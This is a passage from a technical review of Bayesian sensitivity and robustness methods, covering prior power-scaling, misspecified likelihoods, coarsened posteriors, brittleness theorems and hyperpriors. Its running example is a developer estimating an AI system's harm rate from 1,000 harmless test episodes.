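Zero raised to any positive power is zero, so a power-scaled prior allows the same values as the original. If the developer had used a uniform prior that ended at 0.003, P(θ > 0.003) would be zero at every power, and the check would not show that the prior had fixed this result before the test began.

Power-scaling also cannot shift a prior's location alone. A normal prior keeps its mean, and an exponential prior changes its mean only by changing its spread. Kallioinen and colleagues suggest exponential tilting as an additional perturbation, which multiplies the density by e^(tθ). This moves the mean of a normal prior without changing its standard deviation. Tilting also changes a uniform prior. In the running example, t = 4 is just enough to make the claim fail, although this tilt changes the density by only about 1% between harm rates of 0 and 0.003.

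The diagnostic also describes only what happens very close to α = 1. Extrapolating from the slope of −0.103 gives a target quantity of 0.152 when the likelihood is raised to the power α = 0.5, where the exact value is 0.222, and a negative probability at α = 2. Recomputing the target quantity over a range of powers avoids this error, but the alternatives still all come from one narrow family. For example, no power of Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives Beta(2, 1), a prior under which the claim fails.

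*Prior Sensitivity Analysis without Model Re-fit* makes the same criticism, that power-scaling covers only a limited class of priors, and adds that importance sampling may be impractical with many parameters. Its own measure, the Hellinger distance between the two posteriors, accepts any alternative prior. With r for the alternative prior's density divided by the base prior's, the squared distance is

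1 − E[√r] ÷ √E[r]

where both averages are over the base posterior. This solves the problem of the limited class, even when the base prior is uniform. It is less convincing as an answer to the second criticism. The ratio r is the same weight that importance sampling would use, so a few extreme draws can dominate its average too. The paper itself warns that the calculation may become unstable when the alternative prior is wider than the base prior.

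### Current software and related methods

Kallioinen and colleagues released version 1.4.0 of priorsense on 30 September 2026. The package works with models from the Bayesian modelling programs Stan, brms, JAGS and NIMBLE, and with posterior draws from other software. Users need to store the log prior and the log likelihood for every draw. By default, priorsense scales all the priors together to keep the number of checks small. Users can also select individual priors, which matters in hierarchical models because only the top-level priors should change.

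Two options help with the problems in the motorcycle example. The user can supply a function that computes predictions, and the package will check those alongside the parameters. The package can also transform the draws into uncorrelated combinations of parameters, which shows whether the data inform a combination even if they provide little information about each parameter separately. Kallioinen and colleagues caution that such combinations become hard to interpret in larger models. According to *powerscale-sensitivity*, the help page for the package's main function, users can also replace the default distance with another, such as Hellinger or Wasserstein. None of these options would produce a warning for a uniform prior.

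*Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025) proposes a wider range of powers, reducing the prior's power from 1 to 0 and plotting the posterior probability on which an interim decision depends. It recommends reporting the effective sample size with each result. Such a plot shows whether the decision would stay the same if the prior had no weight, but not what a less favourable prior would do. If the developer starts from Beta(0.5, 0.5), the target quantity rises from 0.014 to 0.049 as the power falls to zero, so the claim passes at every power.

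An analyst can also raise only part of the likelihood to a power. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) combines data from two publications with a study of real-world patients. It raises the likelihood of the published data to powers of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and keeps the real-world study at full weight. A developer could do the same when test episodes differ in quality. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 episodes ran in a simulator and 400 in the real environment. Raising only the simulated episodes' likelihood to powers of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 gives P(θ > 0.003) as 0.078, 0.122 and 0.191. The claim therefore holds only if the simulated episodes deserve almost as much weight as the real ones.

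*Power-scaled Bayesian Inference with Score-based Generative Models* (2025) extends power-scaling to priors that a neural network learns from examples. The network generates velocity models, which describe how fast seismic waves travel through underground layers. At a power of 0.25, the samples varied widely and had blurred, broken layers. Higher powers, up to 1.5, gave sharper layers and more consistent samples. Inspecting samples like these is a practical way to judge whether a power is plausible when the prior has no explicit formula.

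Conflict checks can also come before model fitting. *bayprior* (2026) describes an R package that calculates them exactly for conjugate priors. One common check calculates the prior probability of an outcome at least as surprising as the observed one. Under Beta(2, 1), no harm in 1,000 episodes is the least probable result, with a probability of about one in 500,000, so the check would flag a severe conflict. Under the uniform prior, every number of harmful episodes from 0 to 1,000 is equally probable, so no result could count as surprising and this check would not warn the developer either.

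## What changes when the likelihood itself is wrong?

Scaling the likelihood changes how much weight the data receive, but it keeps the assumption that the model has the right form. If that assumption is false, more data will not correct it, because each observation adds another error to the log posterior and the total effect grows. A poor prior enters the log posterior only once, so its influence usually fades as observations accumulate.

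As the number of observations n grows, the average log-likelihood per observation approaches its expected value under the true distribution. The θ that maximizes this expected value gives the closest available model, the one with the smallest relative entropy between the truth and the model. The posterior typically concentrates there, even if the closest model describes the data poorly (Wu and Martin, 2020, *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*). The width of the posterior can be wrong too, because it depends on how much variation the model predicts. If a model sets the standard deviation of the measurements to 1 when it is really 2, the posterior has the right centre, but its 95% interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time, regardless of the number of measurements.

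Small errors in the likelihood matter most in large samples. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, test whether the success rate of a yes-or-no experiment is exactly one half. They give that hypothesis a prior probability of 50% and put a uniform prior on the rate otherwise. If slight errors in the procedure produce 51% successes, the posterior probability of the hypothesis is 95% after 1,000 trials, but less than one in a million after 100,000.

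### Outliers and the tails of a distribution

The tails of the likelihood determine how strongly an outlier affects the posterior. Suppose six measurements are 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5, 11 and 20, the prior on their centre μ is flat, and a decision depends on whether μ exceeds 11. An analyst could use a normal likelihood with standard deviation 1, or a Student-t likelihood with scale 1 and three degrees of freedom. The Student-t has a similar shape in the middle but makes extreme values far more probable.

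| Likelihood | Posterior mean of μ | Posterior standard deviation | P(μ > 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.67 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Student-t | 10.10 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Under the normal model, an observation at distance d from μ pulls the estimate in proportion to d. Under this Student-t model, the pull is 4d/(3 + d²), which peaks at d ≈ 1.7 and then declines. Moving the outlier from 20 to 30 would therefore raise the normal estimate to 13.3 and bring the Student-t estimate closer to 10. With the outlier at 20, estimating the normal model's standard deviation from the data, using a standard vague prior, lowers P(μ > 11) to 0.65 but leaves the estimate at 11.67.

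The Student-t model isn't automatically better. If 20 is a recording error, the analyst should discount it. But if it is a genuine and costly event, a model that almost ignores it estimates the wrong quantity.

### Tests that share an outcome

The running example assumes 1,000 independent episodes. If they instead form 100 groups of ten, and all episodes in a group have the same outcome, like the near-copies considered earlier, P(θ > 0.003) rises from 0.049 to 0.74.

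Dependence is usually less tidy. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model by Klotz with a second parameter λ, the probability that another failure follows a failure. The probability of n tests without failure is

(1 − θ) × (1 − (1 − λ)θ/(1 − θ))ⁿ⁻¹

Setting λ equal to θ gives independent tests. At λ = 0.9, failures come in runs that average ten, and the running example gives P(θ > 0.003) = 0.73, nearly the same as for groups of ten. At λ = 0.5, the probability is 0.22. Even at λ = 0.01, it is 0.0502, just high enough for the claim to fail.

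Nobody can estimate λ from a test without failures, because there is no failure for another to follow. Salako and Zhao therefore ask the assessor for an ordinary prior on the failure rate, plus the probabilities that successive tests are positively or negatively dependent. They then find the lowest confidence in the claim consistent with these judgements. In their example, the limit is one failure in 10,000 demands, a target from the assessment of a British nuclear power station. The assessor gives each kind of dependence a probability of 5%.

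Confidence rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that confidence tends to zero whenever the assessor gives positive dependence any probability. Negative dependence has no visible effect.

The fall comes from the extreme case λ = 1, where the probability of a failure-free test is 1 − θ however long the test runs. Every other explanation of the result becomes less probable as the test continues, unless θ is practically zero. In the running example, suppose the developer keeps the uniform prior on θ but gives positive dependence a probability of 1% and places that 1% as unfavourably as possible. P(θ > 0.003) is then 0.87 after 100 harmless episodes, 0.91 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000.

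Taken literally, λ = 1 means that one harmful episode would make every later one harmful. A developer who resets the system between episodes could reasonably exclude this, and any upper limit on λ below 1 would let confidence grow again in a long enough test. But Salako and Zhao point to more ordinary causes of clustered successes, such as unrepresentatively easy tests or a checker that overlooks failures, which resetting the system would not remove. In a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they also find cases where a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none. Unlike any run of successes, a failure followed by a success rules out λ = 1.

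### Harm that the test does not record

A likelihood also depends on how events are recorded as data. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (Oganisian, 2026) treats imperfectly recorded data in medical studies as unknowns with their own priors. The same approach works for a monitor that detects a fraction s of harmful episodes. The probability of recording no harm in 1,000 episodes is then (1 − sθ)¹⁰⁰⁰, and under the uniform prior the posterior probability P(θ > 0.003) is almost exactly (1 − 0.003s)¹⁰⁰¹.

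| Share of harm detected | P(θ > 0.003) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.049 |
| 99% | 0.051 |
| 90% | 0.067 |
| 50% | 0.22 |

The monitor has to catch at least 99.6% of harmful episodes for the claim to hold. If the developer knows only that s lies between 0.8 and 1, a uniform prior over that range gives 0.069. The test gives almost no information about s, because a low harm rate or a poor monitor could produce the same clean record. The developer would have to measure s separately, for example by planting known harmful episodes and counting how many the monitor catches.

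Borderline cases raise a similar problem. If a reviewer reclassifies one of the 1,000 episodes as harmful, P(θ > 0.003) becomes 0.198, so the definition of harm needs to be settled before anyone looks at the results.

### Conditioning on data close to those observed

Each correction so far requires knowing what is wrong with the model. Miller and Dunson propose a method for cases where the analyst knows only roughly how large the error is. They imagine ideal data X that follow the model exactly, and treat the observed data x as a slightly corrupted version of X. Their coarsened posterior conditions on X being close to x, rather than equal to x as in ordinary Bayesian updating.

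Let D be the relative entropy between the observed proportions and the ideal ones. The analyst assumes that D is less than some tolerance R, and because R is uncertain, gives it an exponential prior with mean 1/α. The probability that R exceeds a particular D is e^(−αD), so averaging over the ideal data that θ could produce gives

coarsened posterior ∝ prior(θ) × E[e^(−αD) | θ]

For large n, the ideal proportions are close to the probabilities that the model assigns. D is then approximately a constant minus the average log-likelihood of the observed data, and e^(−αD) is proportional to the likelihood raised to the power α/n. In smaller samples the ideal proportions also vary by chance. Miller and Dunson approximate this variation by a normal distribution with variance proportional to 1/n, which adds to a variance proportional to 1/α from the tolerance. The resulting power is

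1 ÷ (1 + n/α)

A tempered likelihood is one raised to a power below 1. With the power α/(n + α), n observations count as nα/(n + α), which never exceeds α. In the yes-or-no experiment, Miller and Dunson choose α = 1,250 to tolerate an error of about 2 percentage points in the success rate.

| Trials | Ordinary posterior, 51% successes | Coarsened, 51% successes | Coarsened, 56% successes |
|---|---|---|---|
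| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.009 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.96 | 0.004 |

The figures are posterior probabilities that the true rate is one half. Coarsening tolerates the small discrepancy and still detects the large one. Miller and Dunson say the main drawback is that the posterior can be wider than necessary when the model is more accurate than the analyst feared.

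With no recorded harm, D is almost equal to the fraction of ideal episodes that would have been harmful, so 1/α is the rate of hidden harm that the developer expects to allow for. If that rate is one in 1,000, the tempered likelihood has power 0.5 and P(θ > 0.003) is 0.22. We can calculate the coarsened posterior exactly here, which gives 0.15. The normal approximation is poor for events this rare, although Miller and Dunson found it indistinguishable from the exact answer for rates near one half.

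The two versions agree in very long tests, where the data carry the same weight as α episodes. If the developer allows for hidden harm in one episode in 900, P(θ > 0.003) never falls below 0.067, no matter how many harmless episodes follow.

### Choosing the power from the data

Other methods estimate the power, called the learning rate in this work, from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) shows why this may be necessary. They fitted regressions that assumed constant error variance to data whose variance was not constant. As the sample grew, the posterior put more weight on increasingly complicated models. Their remedy, SafeBayes, predicts each observation from the earlier ones under each candidate power and averages the log-loss (minus the log-likelihood) over the posterior. It then chooses the power with the smallest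 total loss.

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three alternatives. Two match the information in the tempered posterior to a reference. The third, by Syring and Martin, resamples the data and adjusts the power until 95% intervals contain the original estimate 95% of the time. All four methods did reasonably well when the errors came from Student-t distributions with three to five degrees of freedom. When the error variance depended strongly on a predictor, only Syring and Martin's method kept coverage near 95%.

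All four methods failed in a logistic regression with a seriously wrong curve. Changing the power mostly changes the width of a posterior, so it cannot correct an estimate centred in the wrong place.

These methods don't help with a test that recorded no harm. For SafeBayes, the expected loss on episode i under power η is 1/(1 + η(i − 1)), which is smallest at the highest power allowed, η = 1. SafeBayes would choose full weight even if the episodes were copies of each other, since copies are easy to predict. Syring and Martin's method does worse, because it keeps raising the power without limit. Every resampled data set has no harm, and every interval starts at zero, so it always contains the estimate of zero. The developer has to justify the power from knowledge of how the tests were designed.

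### A loss in place of a likelihood

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, go further and remove the need for a model of the data. The analyst specifies a loss l(θ, x) that measures how badly θ fits an observation x, such as |θ − x| when θ is a median. The updated distribution is

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp{−l(θ, x)}

If the loss is minus the log-likelihood, the formula is Bayes' rule. Bissiri and colleagues derive it from a coherence requirement that two observations must give the same result whether the analyst uses them together or one after the other. A fixed power satisfies this requirement, but Miller and Dunson's does not because it falls as n grows, so an analyst who receives new data also has to reweight the old data.

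Targeting the quantity of interest can succeed where tempering fails. Wu and Martin's comparison included a logistic regression meant to find the smallest improvement on a medical scale at which patients report feeling better. They replaced its likelihood with a loss that counts how often a cut-off misclassifies patients. Setting the power with Syring and Martin's method then gave intervals with 95% coverage, while SafeBayes often made them too narrow.

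A loss has no natural scale, however. Doubling it leaves the best θ unchanged but narrows the posterior, which is why *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that the loss's weight needs calibrating against the prior.

In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove that a generalized posterior describes beliefs only if exp{−l(θ, x)}, including any weight on the loss, adds up over all possible data to a total that doesn't depend on θ. Otherwise, they interpret the posterior as a rule for choosing randomly among values of θ, which may be sensible but does not give the probability that θ exceeds a limit.

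An ordinary tempered likelihood fails this test. For one episode with power 0.5, the tempered probabilities add up to √θ + √(1 − θ), which is 1 at θ = 0 but 1.41 at θ = 0.5. A power of 0.1 does pass if the episodes come in groups of ten with identical outcomes, because mixed groups are then impossible and the tempered probabilities of the remaining outcomes add up to 1 for every θ. Tempering can also be justified as an approximation to coarsening, which is ordinary conditioning on less information. A developer who reports a tempered posterior as a probability of harm should therefore say which of these justifications applies.

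### Observations that carry the conclusion

Broderick, Giordano and Meager proposed searching for the smallest subset of the data whose removal would reverse a conclusion. Trying every subset is impractical, since there are 41 billion ways to remove four observations from 1,000. Removing an observation changes its weight in the log-likelihood from 1 to 0, so they approximate the effect of each removal by a derivative with respect to that weight. They rank the observations and add up the largest effects until the total is enough to reverse the conclusion. They then refit the model once without those observations to check the answer.

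For a model fitted by MCMC, the covariance identity gives the derivative as the posterior covariance between the target quantity and that observation's log-likelihood. In the running example, removing any one episode raises P(θ > 0.003) by about 0.00015. The claim holds by a margin of 0.0006, so under this approximation removing four episodes would overturn it, and the exact calculation gives the same result.

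The approximation is rougher for an influential observation. With the six measurements and the normal model, it predicts that removing the outlier will lower the mean by 1.39, but the actual drop is 1.67. P(μ > 11) falls from 0.95 to 0.01, so the conclusion depends on a single measurement. Under the Student-t model, removing the outlier moves the mean by only about 0.1. Reweighting observations is also related to coarsening when coarsening uses total-variation distance. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) shows that, for this distance, reweighting individual observations approximately maximizes the coarsened likelihood in large samples.

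*PosCoSeA* (Ohkubo and Iba, 2026) presents an R package that needs only posterior draws and each observation's log-likelihood at every draw. In simulations with a deliberately wrong regression model, the package's ranking of observations had an average correlation of about 0.98 with the ranking from refits. Ohkubo and Iba also applied it to bird counts from 263 sites in Switzerland. For about 80% of the sites, removing a single site changed the estimated national population by less than 1%, but removing any one of five other sites changed it by 4% to 6%. A different set of sites mattered most for the total at the surveyed sites alone, so an analyst has to repeat the ranking for each target quantity.

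The package also uses these covariances to imitate the bootstrap, which refits a model to many resampled data sets. Ohkubo and Iba estimate that 5,000 refits of the bird model would take 250 days, compared with about a minute for the approximation. In the regression simulations, ordinary 95% posterior intervals contained the true value only 65% to 68% of the time, while the bootstrap intervals contained it 91% to 95% of the time. Coverage stayed further below 95% when the simulated chance of detecting a bird varied in a way the model ignored. With 150 sites, it rose from 12% to 73% for one parameter. Ohkubo and Iba compared the approximation with refits only for removing one observation or site at a time. This is weaker evidence for larger subsets, because the effects of removing each observation or site may not simply add up.

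Influence alone is no reason to discard an observation. If one of the 1,000 episodes had ended in harm, removing it would lower P(θ > 0.003) from 0.198 to 0.0496, just low enough to support the claim, but that episode would be the most informative one in the test. If all 1,000 episodes were harmless, a bootstrap cannot show the developer that such an episode is missing, because every resample is the same data set.

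## Can a tiny change to the model produce any conclusion at all?

Unlike a coarsened posterior, an ordinary posterior makes no allowance for a model that is only close to the truth. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that, under weak conditions, models within an arbitrarily small distance of the base model can produce posterior values across the whole range that the base prior allows. They call this brittleness.

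### A gap at the observed value

Brittleness depends on finely recorded data, so suppose the developer also logs how long each episode took. The base model treats a million possible durations as equally probable, whatever the harm rate, so the durations carry no information about the harm rate and P(θ > 0.003) is still 0.049.

Suppose the first episode took 41.3027 seconds. An adversary makes that duration a billion times less probable whenever θ is 0.003 or less, and spreads the lost probability over the other durations. Nothing changes for higher values of θ, and the probability of harm stays the same for every θ. The new distribution for an episode is within one in a million of the old one in total variation. But because the first episode did take 41.3027 seconds, the likelihood of every harm rate consistent with the claim falls by a factor of a billion, and P(θ > 0.003) rises to practically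 1. If the adversary instead makes that duration less probable for θ above 0.003, P(θ > 0.003) falls to practically 0.

Owhadi and colleagues apply the same technique to a single measurement of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their parameter has a uniform prior, and as it increases, the mean of the distribution moves from near 0 to near 1. Under the original model, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. The altered model divides the density in a narrow interval around 0.5 by a billion unless the parameter is at least 0.999. This change moves the estimate close to 1.

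### What the theorems assume

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, give an explicit condition. Let P_θ be the model's distribution for one observation, and suppose the analyst records each observation to within δ. The adversary may replace each P_θ with any distribution less than a distance α away. The condition is

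largest value of P_θ(an observation within δ of x), over all x and θ < α

The model must also give some probability to every interval. The lowest and highest posterior expectations of the target are then at least as extreme as the lowest and highest values the base prior allows. This holds for any observed values and any number of observations, so collecting more data does not help.

The theorem uses the Prokhorov distance, under which two distributions are also close if moving probability a short way turns one into the other. The result extends to total variation if the parameter space is compact (closed and bounded, for ordinary parameters), the model varies continuously with the parameter, and the target is the probability of a fixed event.

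Most models of continuous measurements meet the condition once δ is small enough. A model that records only harm or no harm never meets it, because a harmless episode has probability 1 when θ = 0. Robustness depends on how probable each outcome is compared with α. Owhadi and colleagues accept that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, but the example with a million durations also has finitely many outcomes, and a change of one in a million was enough there.

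A second theorem covers an analyst who puts a prior on the entire unknown distribution μ of a quantity X, but specifies that prior only for k features of μ, such as the averages of X, X² and so on up to Xᵏ. Many priors fit this specification. Write q for the values of the k features and Bᵢ for the interval around observation i. The upper end of the posterior range reaches the maximum possible value of the target if two conditions hold:

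- For almost every q, some distribution with those features makes μ(Bᵢ) arbitrarily small for at least one i.
- With positive prior probability, q allows a distribution that brings the target arbitrarily close to its maximum while keeping every μ(Bᵢ) above zero.

Similar conditions give the lower end of the posterior range. For the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1, this range approaches the full interval from 0 to 1 as δ shrinks, no matter how many moments the analyst specifies.

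The precision this requires can be extreme. For a uniform prior on the moments and one observation, Owhadi and colleagues report that the highest posterior mean is at least

1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k + 1))

where e is 2.718. For this bound to reach 0.9, δ must be about 10⁻⁶ with one moment, 4 × 10⁻¹¹ with two and 10⁻²³ with five. No instrument records 23 decimal places. Brittleness may begin at coarser precision than the bound implies, but Owhadi and colleagues themselves infer from it that brittleness disappears at a fixed precision once k is large enough.

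### Hindsight and improbable data

The adversary read the log before choosing the duration of 41.3027 seconds. If they had to name a duration before the test, the chance that any of the 1,000 episodes would match it would be 0.1%. That chance is low only because the gap is small. If the gap covered durations with a total probability of 0.001, the chance that at least one episode would fall into it would be 63%.

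Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst-case priors always depend on the data, so this objection would rule out all of robust Bayesian analysis. They also reject the weaker complaint that these priors depend on the data too much, because they see no way to define "too much" without circular reasoning. Still, some worst cases depend on the data more than others. In the running example, the worst contamination of the prior lies just above 0.003 after any number of harmless episodes, whereas a gap at 41.3027 seconds has this effect only if an episode lasted exactly that long.

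Owhadi and Scovel (2014), in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, study how the posterior varies over random data sets as the sample grows, so that the change to the model is not chosen with hindsight. They still find that inference is not robust. If a prior gives no probability to the neighbourhood of the true distribution, its posterior can never concentrate there, but moving a tiny amount of prior probability to the true distribution can make the posterior converge to it.

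Owhadi and Scovel wrote a blog post updating the paper *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, under the same title. In the comments, the statistician Christian Hennig objected that nobody would choose a prior that excludes a serious candidate. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that a prior covering every candidate is robust in this sense if the parameter space is compact and the model is correct. But they answered that even a smooth and reasonable-looking prior can fail if the model is wrong.

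Another objection is that the altered models predict the observed data badly. An adversary who uses a gap to force a conclusion multiplies the marginal likelihood by about that conclusion's original posterior probability. This makes the marginal likelihood about 840,000 times smaller in Owhadi and colleagues' example with a single measurement, but only 20 times smaller in the running example, where the conclusion that θ exceeds 0.003 already had a probability of 0.049.

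Even a factor of 20 matters if the analyst keeps the base model as an alternative. If the altered model has a prior probability of 1% and the base model 99%, P(θ > 0.003) rises only to 0.0499, so the claim still passes. In the brittleness theorems, the adversary can instead replace the base model entirely.

An analyst could also exclude models that make the observed data too improbable. Owhadi and colleagues test this for an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 whose mean is 3/8 on average. Before any data are seen, the probability of a value above 3/4 can be at most 1/2. They require every distribution in the class to give the data a probability within some factor of the same reference value. A factor of 1 keeps the upper bound at 1/2, but then the analyst learns nothing from the data. A factor of 2 raises the bound to 0.8, and a factor of 10 raises it to 0.99. If the limit applies to each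 observation, even a 1% tolerance raises the bound to 0.88 after 100 observations and practically 1 after 1,000. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

This conflict is less severe if the analyst trusts the base likelihood to within some factor for each value of θ. If the likelihood could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, the posterior odds can at most quadruple. After 2,000 harmless episodes, this raises P(θ > 0.003) from 0.0024 to 0.0097, so the claim still passes easily. If the error can accumulate over episodes, the factor per episode must stay below about 1.0015. Above that, the possible error grows faster than the evidence, so the worst case worsens as the test gets longer.

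### Dilation

Owhadi and colleagues describe brittleness as an extreme form of dilation. In dilation, observing data widens the range of results over a class of priors, as the 1,000 harmless episodes did under 1% contamination. Sometimes the range widens no matter what the analyst observes.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a second coin that lands heads with unknown probability p. The class of priors contains every p from 0 to 1, and all of them give the fair coin a probability of 1/2 of having landed heads. The analyst then learns only whether the coins match. If they match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is

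(p/2) ÷ (p/2 + (1 − p)/2) = p

If they differ, it is 1 − p. Either answer widens the range from exactly 1/2 to everything between 0 and 1.

Dilation occurs here because what a match implies depends on p, and the analyst knows nothing about p. Banning hindsight or improbable data would not prevent it, since no one chose p after seeing the result and a match has probability 1/2 under every p. The altered duration model has a similar effect because it makes an irrelevant duration highly informative about harm.

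### Recording less

The developer can avoid the adversary's gap by ignoring the durations. If the record shows only whether harm occurred, a total-variation change of α can shift the harm rate by at most α. A change of one in a million can then raise P(θ > 0.003) to at most 0.0496, compared with practically 1 when the record included durations. The claim still holds, but its original margin was so small that a change of about four in a million would overturn it. A change of 0.001 could raise the probability to 0.32.

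This reply is an objection to the premise that the analyst must use the data at full precision. Owhadi and Scovel largely accept the objection. When David Rohde suggested dividing the scale into a few intervals, they agreed that a coarse enough division gives robustness but loses some ability to converge on the exact truth. Owhadi and colleagues also suggest using simpler models when information is limited. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior applies the same idea without discarding columns from the log. It conditions on data close to those observed, so a gap around one exact value has little effect.

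The developer still has to decide what to discard. If long episodes were more dangerous, ignoring their durations would remove the adversary's opportunity, but it would also discard evidence about harm.

### Which distance?

Other mathematicians have proved that posteriors are stable under small changes in the data when the model is fixed. These results don't conflict with the brittleness theorems, which concern changes to the model. Much of the work on stability involves inverse problems, in which an analyst infers a hidden cause, such as the structure of underground rock, from noisy measurements. *Well-Posed Bayesian Geometric Inverse Problems Arising in Subsurface Flow* (2014), which builds on work by Andrew Stuart, calls a problem well-posed if the posterior changes continuously with the data in Hellinger distance or total variation. In *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*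 (2019), Jonas Latz proved continuity in Hellinger distance under much weaker conditions and extended the result to relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

Björn Sprungk addresses changes to the model in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*. Let Z be the marginal likelihood, scaled so that the highest likelihood is 1. He proves that the total variation distance between two posteriors is at most

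- 2/Z times the total variation distance between their priors, if the likelihood is the same
- 1/Z times the average difference between their log-likelihoods under the prior, if the prior is the same and neither scaled likelihood exceeds 1.

*Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) reports that researchers have used one of Sprungk's related bounds to choose measurements that limit the effect of model errors.

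In the running example Z is 1/1001, so the bounds are loose. The first bound guarantees that the claim survives a change of prior only if the total variation distance is below about 0.0000003. The exact calculation for contamination allowed about 40 times as much. As harmless episodes accumulate, Z shrinks and the guarantee weakens further.

The stability and brittleness theorems are compatible because they measure changes to the likelihood differently. Owhadi and colleagues, who proved brittleness, compare the distributions of all possible data for each θ, while Sprungk, who proved stability, compares the likelihoods of the observed data, averaged over θ. The adversary's single alteration to the duration model is tiny by Owhadi and colleagues' measure but large by Sprungk's.

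| Measure of the change | Size |
|---|---|
| Total variation, one episode | 0.000001 |
| Relative entropy, one episode | 0.00002 |
| Hellinger distance, one episode | 0.0007 |
| Total variation, all 1,000 episodes | 0.001 |
| Log-likelihood of the actual data, averaged over the prior | 0.062 |
| Log-likelihood of the actual data, for θ below the limit | 20.7 |

With an average difference of 0.062, Sprungk's bound is 62. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not rule out a complete change in the posterior, which is what occurs here.

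The table also shows that switching to Hellinger distance or relative entropy is not enough. Both remain small between distributions over all possible data, because the adversary changed only a very improbable outcome. Hellinger distance approaches zero whenever total variation does. Relative entropy does rule out a gap with exactly zero probability, but lowering the probability there by a factor of a billion gives a relative entropy of only 0.00002.

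Owhadi and colleagues also object to relative entropy because discrete data cannot establish that two distributions are close by this measure, and because it is usually infinite between any two distributions in models of unknown functions. They consider closeness in relative entropy a strong assumption for certifying a safety-critical system. They cite Gustafson and Wasserman's result that local sensitivity grows without limit as data accumulate, even for a family of measures that includes relative entropy and Hellinger distance. But they acknowledge that measuring changes by relative entropy does give robustness on average over random data sets.

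Sprungk's measure is also hard to bound in practice. An analyst can calculate it for a specific alternative model, but knowing that a model predicts well on average does not limit its error on one exact record. To bound the error at the observed data, the analyst needs a reason to rule out sharp gaps, such as knowledge that similar durations should have similar probabilities at every harm rate. A developer who claims robustness to changes of up to one in a million therefore has to specify the distance and the data the claim covers. In total variation, the claim about the harm rate holds under every such change if the record contains only harm outcomes, but not if it also contains durations.

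## Why do priors on hyperparameters matter in hierarchical and nonparametric models?

In a hierarchical model, a conclusion can depend heavily on a prior that the analyst barely thought about. The model covers several groups, such as schools, patients or test environments, and treats their effects as draws from a common distribution, often a normal one with mean μ and standard deviation σ. σ is a hyperparameter, and its prior is a hyperprior. If σ is zero, all groups have the same effect and the model gives them all the same estimate. If σ is large, each group's estimate depends almost entirely on its own data.

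The number of groups limits how precisely σ can be estimated. Suppose eight groups had so much data that their effects were known exactly, and those effects had a standard deviation of s. Under a prior that is flat in log σ, the 95% interval for σ would still run from 0.66s to 2.0s. With three groups it would run from 0.52s to 6.3s, and more observations within the groups would not narrow it.

The same problem can affect the running example. Suppose the 1,000 harmless episodes come from ten environments, 100 in each, and the developer wants to deploy the system in an eleventh. If every environment has the same harm rate, the probability that this rate exceeds 0.003 is 0.049, as before. Suppose instead that the rates vary around an average m, following a Beta(100m, 100(1 − m)) distribution (a standard deviation of about 0.003 when m is 0.001), with a uniform prior on m. The probability that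 the eleventh environment's rate exceeds 0.003 then rises to about 0.13. The test results are only 1.4 times as probable under this model as under a common rate, so the choice between the two models depends mostly on the hyperprior.

### Eight schools, then three

The standard illustration uses data that Donald Rubin published in 1981. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) describes how eight schools ran randomized experiments on short coaching courses for the verbal part of the SAT. The estimated gains were 28, 8, −3, 7, −1, 1, 18 and 12 points, with standard errors of 15, 10, 16, 11, 9, 11, 10 and 18. If the effect were the same at every school, the estimate would be 7.7 points.

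For a given σ, the estimate for the first school is

m + (28 − m) × σ² ÷ (σ² + 15²)

where m is the weighted average of all the schools' gains at that σ. The likelihood of σ, averaged over the school effects and a flat prior on μ, is highest at σ = 0. Relative to that peak it is 0.80 at σ = 5, 0.40 at σ = 10 and 0.05 at σ = 20. The data therefore count against a very large spread, but cannot rule out a spread of zero.

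Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, compared several priors on these data, then on only the first three schools. The table gives results for his priors and for an exponential prior explained below. An inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior on σ² is the same as a gamma(ε, ε) prior on the precision, 1/σ².

| Prior | Median σ, eight schools | First school's estimate | Median σ, three schools | First school's estimate |
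|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on σ | 5.2 | 11.4 | 23 | 21 |
| Half-Cauchy on σ, scale 25 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 11 | 17 |
| Exponential on σ, 5% above 50 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 8 | 16 |
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) on σ² | 1.2 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 11 |
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) on σ² | 0.6 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 13 |

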